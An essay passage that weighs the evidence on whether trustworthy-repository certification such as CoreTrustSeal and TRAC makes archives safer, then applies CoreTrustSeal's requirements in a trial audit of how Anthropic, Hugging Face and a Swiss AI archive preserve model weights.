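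Lighter schemes seem to have similar effects. *The Perceived Value of Acquiring Data Seals of Approval* (Donaldson, Dillo and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 15 people whose repositories held that seal, a predecessor of CoreTrustSeal. Many had finally written down what staff knew but had not recorded. The sample probably favours the seal, since only 23% of those invited took part and six of the 15 had sat on its board. The researchers also counted mentions of each benefit, but they included negative remarks, so a high count shows only that people often talked about the subject.

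Frank's earlier study of disaster planning, excerpted by Digital Scholarship, found that when repositories wrote a formal disaster plan, an audit had usually prompted it. A written plan helps when the one person who knows the system is away, but it does not prove that anyone can carry it out.

Improvement after the first certificate is harder to detect. Thirty-six repositories renewed a Data Seal of Approval or CoreTrustSeal certificate between 2010 and 2020, and most of their compliance scores changed by no more than five points out of 64. Increases were more common than decreases. Many repositories had started near the maximum, which left little room to improve. The scores also began as the repositories' own ratings.

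### Whether a seal raises trust

Funders show the clearest response to certificates, partly because some require them. CLARIN, a European network of language data repositories, made the Data Seal of Approval a condition of its financial support. This requirement gives repositories a good reason to apply, whether or not the seal makes their files safer.

Several of Donaldson and colleagues' interviewees also said the seal reassured depositors, but they disagreed about its effect on data users. One thought it increased users' confidence, another said users did not know or care about it, and a third thought it might help if repositories explained it better. In Frank's interviews, one person said nobody had ever asked about certification but people seemed vaguely reassured to hear of it. Another believed the repository would have lost business without certification.

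Donaldson (2020), in *Certification information on trustworthy digital repository websites*, examined the sites of 91 certified repositories. Nearly three-quarters displayed a seal, but only a little over a third explained the certification process. Research on consumer seals suggests that people have to recognise and understand a seal before it affects them, so many visitors probably learn little from the seals on these sites. All of this evidence comes from staff or websites. A direct test would be to show users the same repository with and without a seal and compare how much they trusted it.

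### Whether certified repositories keep material safer

Donaldson wrote in 2020 that nobody knew whether certified repositories preserve material better than they did before certification, or better than uncertified repositories do. Among Frank's interviewees, even those who valued their certificates did not say that certification had made their files more secure or better preserved.

Counting closures would be a first step towards testing whether certification helps repositories survive. About 6% of the repositories that Strecker and colleagues studied had closed. At that rate, about 16 of 263 certified repositories would close, or about eight if certification halved the risk. A difference of that size might be detectable, but certification might not be the cause. Certified repositories are mostly at well-funded institutions in richer countries, as Frank points out in Plummer (2022), *Why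 we need to rethink risk in digital data preservation*, and money helps a repository both to apply and to survive. Donaldson also cites Seles, who found that the standards assume resources that several East African countries lack. A fair comparison would match repositories by age, funding and host institution, and follow them from before certification.

It would also have to distinguish the end of an organisation from the loss of its holdings. Canadiana.org, which earned a TRAC certificate in 2015, merged three years later with another Canadian body, which took over its preservation work. CoreTrustSeal (2026) counts orderly closure as continuity, as well as indefinite operation. That is reasonable, because a depositor can tolerate the end of a repository if the files reach a competent successor. But researchers would then need to know what happened to the files, and repositories have little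 reason to publicise losses.

Despite her criticisms, Frank believes that going through certification improves repositories. That is plausible, since a repository that discovers a missing policy can fix it. The size of the benefit is unknown, so a depositor should not accept fewer copies or a weaker contract just because a custodian is certified.

### Documents and working systems

Frank's wider project covered 42 people, half of them repository staff and the rest auditors, their advisers and people who had written the standard. They largely agreed on the dangers, such as loss of funding, legal trouble and failing technology, but disagreed about what proves that a repository has dealt with them. People further from the daily work were more willing to accept good documents as proof.

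The standard's writers and the auditors generally saw a succession plan as protection against a loss of funding, but several repository staff had supplied one without believing that it would save the content. One wondered why funders would give a second repository money they had refused the first. Another pointed out that a closed repository cannot hold its successor to their agreement. Auditors had doubts too, and one wanted to know how often a repository had tested its plan and with what kinds of data.

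A related complaint is that auditors judge a repository against its own promises. One of Frank's interviewees said that auditors certify that "you do what you say you do", not that you do something good. Another thought this made scores impossible to compare. CLOCKSS's score of 14 out of 15, which it advertises as the highest TRAC score ever awarded, does not establish that its articles are safer than those in Portico, which scored 11. The scores still help identify weak areas, since the auditors explained their concerns in published reports.

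These interviews are imperfect evidence because some people were recalling audits from years earlier, and staff who had spent months earning a certificate may have wanted to defend it. If anything, that bias would make their criticisms more credible.

Rosenthal found the CLOCKSS audit useful but objected to its cost. He argued that the main reason future readers will lose content is that nobody could afford to preserve it, so spending money on certification can cause more content to be lost. He also feared that auditors would penalise sensible designs that do not fit OAIS.

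William Kilbride of the Digital Preservation Coalition argued in a talk about AI (DPC, 2023) that people trust a repository's staff and processes, not the repository itself. If he is right, a certificate can become misleading well before it expires, because the staff who earned it may leave. He also doubted that OAIS could cope with AI systems that are huge, secretive and always changing. He thought it might work for a small, self-contained system if people knew exactly what they needed to reproduce and those needs stayed the same. A fixed set of open weights with its software comes fairly close to that. His objection applies much more strongly to preserving a commercial chatbot with its search tools and constant updates.

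### How certifiers can reply

The TRAC checklist covers more than policies. ICPSR's *TRAC* (2009), from a large American social science data archive, gives the checklist's suggested evidence for backups, which includes logs and "firedrills" to test them. Under another criterion, reproduced in DLTJ's *Trustworthy Repositories Audit & Certification* (2007), a repository commits to providing measurements of its files' integrity on demand. CRL's auditors also did some testing themselves, such as inspecting 200 articles from Portico and watching CLOCKSS repair a damaged test file.

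CoreTrustSeal cannot afford site visits. According to its *Financial Statement 2025* (2026), it spent €34,969 that year and awarded 56 certificates, or about €620 for each. Its reviewers are volunteers. A single site visit could easily cost more than €620, so the complaint about relying on documents applies most strongly to the most common certificate.

The best defense of certification is that outsiders can read the evidence. CoreTrustSeal archives every successful application under a permanent identifier, according to its *Application and certification process*. It deletes the attachments, however, so a depositor may see a summary of a succession agreement but not the agreement. The Data Seal of Approval also published its holders' self-assessments, and one person interviewed by Donaldson and colleagues had used them to see how other repositories were doing. CLOCKSS went further and published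 documents from its TRAC audit, and Rosenthal notes that its certificate requires it to keep them up to date.

Repeated review should catch problems that develop after the first certificate, and CoreTrustSeal requires it every three years. Repeat audits are much rarer under TRAC, and CLOCKSS believes it is the only archive to have completed a second one. One of Frank's interviewees preferred to "coast" rather than go through another audit unless libraries or publishers pressed for it.

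CoreTrustSeal also recruits its reviewers from certified repositories, so they know the daily work. Frank told Plummer that, in early findings, staff under this scheme did not see certification as a performance, whereas many staff at TRAC repositories had. That may make the reviews more honest, though colleagues in a small field may also hesitate to criticize one another harshly.

### How to read the lapsed certificates

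Of the 263 CoreTrustSeal repositories that Dolinar counted in November 2025, 133 had a valid certificate and 130 did not. Those 130 had not necessarily failed a review. Some may have been renewing late, since an application can take up to two years. Others may have merged, closed, switched to another scheme, or decided that renewal was not worth the €3,000 fee and weeks of work.

CoreTrustSeal's home page showed 160 certified repositories at about the same time. This count is probably higher because a repository stays on the public list for six months after its certificate expires. About 50 certificates come up for renewal each year, so up to 25 repositories could be in that period at once, which would account for most of the difference.

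The total of 263 is harder to explain. In *Repository Staff Attitudes about the Value of Trustworthy Digital Repository Certification*, Frank counted about 85 current and 38 expired certificates in April 2023, a total of 123. To reach 263 by November 2025, CoreTrustSeal would have had to certify 140 new repositories in 31 months. At 50 certificates a year, it would have awarded only about 130, including renewals, so the two counts probably use different definitions. If the 263 includes holders of older seals, some of the 130 repositories never had a CoreTrustSeal certificate to renew.

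Interpreting the lapses requires knowing how many of these repositories applied for renewal, how many were rejected, and how many are still running with their data intact. CoreTrustSeal publishes only successful applications, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a repository was rejected or never applied. If most of the 130 are still doing good work, the lapses suggest that they didn't consider the seal worth renewing, but if many have lost data, that would cast serious doubt on how much protection certification provides.

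### Which well-known archives are certified

| Archive | Certificate | Latest certification |
|---|---|---|
| Portico | TRAC | 2010 |
| HathiTrust, a shared library of digitised books | TRAC | 2011 |
| Chronopolis, an American preservation network | TRAC | 2012 |
| Scholars Portal | TRAC | 2013 |
| CLOCKSS | TRAC | 2018 |
| ICPSR | CoreTrustSeal | 2024 |
| Internet Archive | Apparently none | – |

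ICPSR's *CoreTrustSeal* traces the outside assessments of ICPSR back to 2006, when ICPSR was a test case for the draft of what became TRAC. The Internet Archive has preserved web pages for thirty years, but it was not among the six repositories with TRAC certificates and does not appear to hold any of the other main certificates. Depositors therefore have no auditor's report to consult, though the lack of a certificate is not evidence that the Internet Archive looks after its pages badly.

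An old certificate is also weak evidence about present practice. Portico was audited more than sixteen years ago, before today's large AI models existed, and its technology and staff may have changed since.

### Tests a depositor can run

Reilly, in *Planning for Digital Preservation*, turned the TRAC criteria into 20 questions for storage providers while he was president of CRL. He advised customers to ask for references from existing clients and examples of the files a provider accepts. Depositors can also ask to see the system at work, with or without a certificate:

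1. Retrieve a random item. The depositor should choose it with a random number, so that staff cannot pick a file they know is sound, then compare its hash with the depositor's own record and try to open it. If 5% of a collection were damaged, 59 random items would have a 95% chance of including a bad one. For a single model, it is better to retrieve the whole package once and run it offline. An archive that keeps its contents closed should still be able to return a depositor's own files for a test, but the contract has to allow this.
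2. Ask for the log of the last repair. It should record when a check failed, which copy was damaged, where the replacement came from and whether staff checked it afterwards. A repository that has never needed a repair can show its latest completed check instead. The depositor could then supply a small test file and ask staff to damage one copy, as the LOCKSS team did for CLOCKSS's auditors. If nobody notices the damage by the next scheduled check, the system is not working as promised.
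3. Ask the named successor to confirm. The depositor should write to it directly and ask whether the agreement is still in force, whether it covers the whole collection, who would pay, and when the two institutions last practised a transfer. Recker and colleagues warn that closures often come as a surprise and leave little time to find a willing successor. A successor that has never heard of the agreement, or that cannot accept the largest files, is a good reason to deposit another copy elsewhere.

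## Auditing today's arrangements for keeping model weights

Outsiders cannot run these tests on a model if its maker lets nobody retrieve the files. But custodians' public statements show what they have promised and sometimes what they do. CoreTrustSeal's requirements are a convenient checklist for assessing such statements from three custodians: Anthropic, which stores its own models; Hugging Face, the public hub for open-weight models; and the Gen AI Archive, a new project in Switzerland.

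### What each custodian has promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models, and of any models it uses heavily in its own work from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, staff interview it about its development and use, and store the transcript with their own analysis. They also record any preferences it expresses about later models, though Anthropic has not promised to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. Its requests included a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic acted on both.

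Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 versions that the company had retired by the end of November 2026, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Requests to a retired model normally fail. The exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers and to programmers who apply. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model was unusually popular with users and researchers. The company also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, after it expressed an interest during its retirement interview in sharing its "musings". Anthropic has not promised similar treatment for other models, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number, but it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

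Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and its storage terms have become less generous. In December 2024 its co-founder Julien Chaumond, posting as julien-c (2024), wrote that public storage was free and, barring blatant abuse, unlimited. In February 2026 the company started selling extra public storage from $12 per terabyte per month, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Under its *Storage limits*, free accounts now get public space on a "best-effort" basis, individual subscribers get up to 10 terabytes, and the largest class of organisation gets at least 200 terabytes.

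The third arrangement has barely begun. The Internet Archive (2026) announced in May that Internet Archive Switzerland and the University of St. Gallen's School of Computer Science "aim to begin archiving AI models". Damian Borth, a professor at the university, leads the work. According to heise's *Humanity's Memory*, the project aims to keep both the models and their output, so that people can later understand how algorithms shaped society. The announcement gives no budget, timetable or access rules. It also lists no holdings, so the archive may not hold any weights yet.

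Other large developers seem to have promised less than Anthropic. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2025 that the company had gone further than any other AI lab he had seen. His impression is a year old, and Google, Meta or xAI may have policies he did not know about. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. His remark was informal, covered only one model, and gave no date or terms. Meta and xAI have published the weights of some of their models, so others can keep copies whatever the companies do later.

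### The trial audit

The marks in the next table are based on the statements described above. "No public evidence" means those statements contain no evidence on the point. "Not assessed" means the point depends on other material, such as Hugging Face's terms of service and backup arrangements or either company's security policies.

| Requirements | Anthropic's storage | Hugging Face | Gen AI Archive |
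|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, ethics, governance, expertise (R01, R04–R06) | Partly met: a clear promise, but no named team or budget | Partly met: open access, but no promise to preserve | Partly met: a stated aim and a named leader, but no budget or rules |
| Rights (R02) | Met: Anthropic can copy and convert its own models | Partly met: many licences allow copying, but owners can delete | No public evidence |
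| Continuity (R03) | Not met: the promise may end with the company | Not assessed | No public evidence |
| Provenance, deposit, quality, workflows (R07, R08, R10, R11) | Partly met: a clear rule on which models to keep, but no published procedures | Partly met: a history of changes, which owners can erase | No public evidence |
| Preservation plan (R09) | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
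| Discovery and reuse (R12, R13) | Partly met: a public list, but only one retired model still available | Partly met: easy to find and download, but documentation varies | No public evidence |
| Storage and integrity (R14) | No public evidence | Partly met: a hash for every large file; backups and checks not assessed | No public evidence |
| Infrastructure and security (R15, R16) | Not assessed | Not assessed | No public evidence |

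None of the three could get the seal on this evidence. The Gen AI Archive's blanks are probably due more to its being new than to any fault, since few archives publish procedures before they have holdings. Anthropic's blanks are harder to excuse, because it has been retiring models since 2024 and could fill in several of the blanks with an afternoon of writing.

### Continuity and rights

R03 covers what happens after a custodian closes, but Anthropic has promised to keep the weights only while the company exists. thezvi pointed out that the models' survival therefore depends on the company's, and suggested that Anthropic also promise to have someone else take over the weights until they are safe to release. A named successor with a signed agreement would probably raise the mark to "met".

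Secrecy explains the lack of outside copies much better than the cost of storage does. Anthropic keeps the sizes of its models secret, but if all 20 retired versions were as large as Kimi K3, five copies of each would take up 156 terabytes. At the $100 per terabyte per year assumed earlier for V4 Pro, storing them would cost about $16,000 a year. Amazon and Google also run Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates, so a model may stay in service there after Anthropic has retired it. Those copies exist to serve customers, and Anthropic's promise does not oblige either company to keep them.

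Hugging Face lets whoever uploads a model delete it permanently. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its models from the hub, including a widely used version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, although other users put copies back online. The model survived because its licence let people copy it and many had done so. A model that only a few people had downloaded would have been much less likely to survive.

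The hub's rules also give unpopular models a weak claim to space. Hugging Face asks that large uploads be as useful to the community as possible, and gives likes and downloads as signs of usefulness. This is a fair way to share out free storage, but an archive needs nearly the reverse, because downloads usually fall as a model ages and the models with the fewest downloads are the least likely to have copies elsewhere. Storing Kimi K3 at the rate for the smaller add-ons would cost about $225 a year, which is affordable for a company but a lot for a hobbyist preserving somebody else's old model.

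The Gen AI Archive has the most promising legal form. It belongs partly to an independent foundation, and the Internet Archive lists three sister libraries, in the United States, Canada and Europe, that could take over its holdings. However, no agreement between them about AI models is public, and because they share a founder and possibly donors, they could get into trouble at the same time. The two partners would also have to decide which of them owns the copies and which pays for them.

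What the archive can collect will depend on rights. An open licence such as DeepSeek's lets it copy a model without asking. For secret weights it would need the developer's consent, and developers would want to know who could open the files. Internet Archive Switzerland has rejected dark archives for its separate project on endangered records. If it applied the same principle to AI, companies like Anthropic would almost certainly refuse to deposit anything. It has not announced a policy for models and could reasonably allow sealed deposits, since sealing a model for thirty years does not hide history as sealing a police file does.

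### Integrity

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many copies of Claude 1.0 exist, where they are, or when someone last checked them. Anthropic could publish the SHA-256 hash of every weight file without revealing anything useful to a thief. If a copy turned up after a bankruptcy, its new custodian could then use the hashes to prove that it was the original. Anthropic could also publish the number of copies and the date of the last full check, ideally confirmed by an outside auditor.

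For each large file in a model's folder, Hugging Face keeps a short pointer with the file's size and SHA-256 hash, and stores the file itself separately. If the owner deletes the file but leaves the history alone, the pointer remains in the history, and anyone with another copy of the file can still check that copy against the hash. But the owner can also compress the history into a single entry, which permanently removes the earlier versions and the record of them. An archive that copies models from Hugging Face should therefore save the hashes at the same time.

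A published hash does not show that anyone regularly rereads the stored file, which is what R14 is mainly about.

### Preservation plan and reuse

Anthropic's promise mentions weights, reports and interviews, but not the tokenizer, the inference software or the system prompts. Anthropic wants to be able to offer old models again, so its engineers may well be keeping these things too. An auditor would still want to see a list of what has been kept, because people who assume a colleague saved the old software are often wrong.

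Anthropic still serves Opus 3, which is good evidence that it can keep an old model running. This is weaker evidence that it can revive a model from storage, because Opus 3 has never been out of service. A much better test of revival would be to bring back Claude 1.0, which was retired in November 2024, and compare its answers with answers recorded before then.

Even a model in continuous service can become harder to study. In the October 2026 version of its programming interface, Anthropic removed "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. To repeat a 2024 experiment on Opus 3 at the original temperature, a researcher would have to use an earlier version of the interface, while one is still available. A preservation plan would keep an old interface for old models, or at least record what the settings did.

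Fast-moving development creates another gap, because companies may keep only finished products and lose the many versions in between, a concern raised on vale.rocks. Anthropic's rule would let it discard an intermediate version that it neither released nor used heavily, even if that version would later have explained how some behaviour arose. Keeping every version would be excessive, but a company could save a few from each training run and record why it chose them.

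Hugging Face does best on reuse. Anyone can search for an open model, download it and run it without asking the company that made it. How well this will work in twenty years depends on what the uploader supplied. Hugging Face requires a descriptive card for large datasets, but its storage rules have no similar requirement for models. With little effort, the hub could encourage better packages by marking models that include exact software versions and reference outputs.

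### Where the requirements fit badly

All three arrangements would have trouble passing CoreTrustSeal's entry test. Anthropic mentions users and researchers who would miss a retired model, but it has promised access only to Opus 3, so its other retired models have no designated community. Hugging Face serves "the AI community", a description too broad to show what its users know, and it mostly stores files as they arrive instead of actively preserving them.

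The lack of a designated community is mostly a drafting problem. A closed store could define its community as custodian-approved engineers who can run a language model from a complete package. The package would then have to include anything such an engineer would lack. The company would also have to decide whether it will ever approve anyone. A store that will never admit a user does not need to keep its files understandable, and CoreTrustSeal is right not to treat it as an archive.

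Access is a more serious difficulty. R01 requires a mission to provide it, and archives score better under R12 and R13 if their holdings are easy to find and use. This is sensible for research data, and the scheme already allows restrictions on data that could identify people. But those restrictions protect only the people in the data, while dangerous weights could be used to harm anyone. On a simple reading of the requirements, Hugging Face would score better than a sealed vault as a place to keep the weights of a model that could help attackers break into hospitals.

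Auditors could ask for the widest access that is safe, and count supervised use of a model as access even if nobody receives the files. The custodian would have to explain each restriction and review it on a fixed date, so that a company couldn't permanently withhold an embarrassing model just by calling it dangerous.

The requirements also don't protect the model itself, only depositors, users and the people described in the data. The closest precedent is R04, which requires a repository to protect patients in a medical dataset even though they neither deposited it nor use it. But patients or their relatives can complain, while nobody is responsible for raising a model's interests, if it has any. A custodian could ignore those interests completely and still meet all sixteen requirements.

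### Three possible amendments

The smallest change would be to R08, under which a custodian sets out what it accepts. R08 could list a model's possible interests as a reason for keeping it, alongside its value to researchers. Simon Willison, whom thezvi quotes, strongly supports archiving weights but regards this reason as science fiction. He describes current models as stateless numbers that companies copy and discard a billion times a day. The change would make no practical difference for a famous model, which historians will want anyway, but it would matter for a model that nobody downloads or whose maker would prefer people to forget it.

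Taken literally, the amendment would cover far too much. If the two million models on Hugging Face averaged only five gigabytes each, one copy of each would take up ten petabytes and cost about $1 million a year at $100 per terabyte. Many are small variants of the same few originals, and many only classify images or text. A custodian needs a threshold that its staff can apply without having to decide whether a model is conscious. Anthropic's rule of keeping whatever it has released or used heavily is a good start for a single developer. A public archive might keep each original conversational model in full and only a record of how its variants differ.

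The possibility that a model has interests is also a better reason to keep its weights than to publish or run them. The pseudonymous writer Janus, also quoted by thezvi, reports that Opus 3 expresses great worry that people will make corrupted versions of it. In those conversations, it preferred trustworthy stewards and accepted publication of its weights only if there was no other good option. A few conversations cannot establish what a model wants, but they are enough to show that publishing its weights is not obviously kind to it.

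The second amendment, an independent guardian, would belong in R05, on governance. Somebody other than the developer would appoint the guardian to look after the model's possible interests. The custodian would have to notify the guardian and then wait, say, 90 days before deleting, transferring, altering or reviving the model. If a new owner of Anthropic decided today to delete the ten least popular old models, outsiders might not find out. A guardian with a contractual right to notice could object in public, go to court, or find a foundation willing to take the files. A reader commenting on the essay by vale.rocks suggested that a central charitable foundation hold old models, and such a body could also appoint guardians.

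The main objection is that a guardian may have no reliable way to learn a model's interests. Anthropic acknowledges that context, a model's trust in the company, and its doubts that the interview is genuine can all bias retirement interviews. Some users found Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers hard to believe because the model had seemed distressed in their own conversations about retirement. Several people proposed outside interviewers. thezvi likes the idea of collecting many interviews, but points out that both outsiders and companies can steer a model, outsiders towards drama and companies towards calm. A guardian should therefore commission several interviews in different settings, keep the full prompts, and treat the answers as weak evidence.

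Given that uncertainty, a guardian should have the power to delay a decision but seldom to overrule one. A delay does little harm when the alternative is permanent deletion. A veto would let one person, acting on a theory of machine minds, override a court protecting someone's medical records or a safety team worried about a leak. The developer should also pay the guardian's costs in advance, since a guardian who depends on an annual fee has a reason not to object.

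The third amendment would add rules for running a stored model again, partly under R04 and partly under R13. The rules should cover who may request a run, for what purpose, on which machines and for how long, and what happens to the records afterwards. Opus 3 is a useful test case. Anthropic has decided who can use it and intends to grant applications generously. It reviews the model's essays before posting them and has said it will rarely veto one. But the company decides both the rules and the exceptions, and no independent body hears appeals.

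Opus 3 also shows why the purpose matters. Paying customers and researchers benefit from using the model, but that doesn't show that running it benefits the model itself. If a company ever owed a model redress, selling more access to it should not count. The newsletter comes closer to benefiting the model because it was a response to a preference the model expressed, although Anthropic helped shape that preference by suggesting a blog.

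These rules would have no effect on weights that are already public, because anyone with a copy can ignore them. For closed weights, they are fairly easy to audit. The auditor could pick one past revival at random and ask for the request, the approval, the guardian's comments and the log of when the model was switched off. If the custodian has never revived a model, it could rehearse with a small open-weight one, which would also test whether its packages work.
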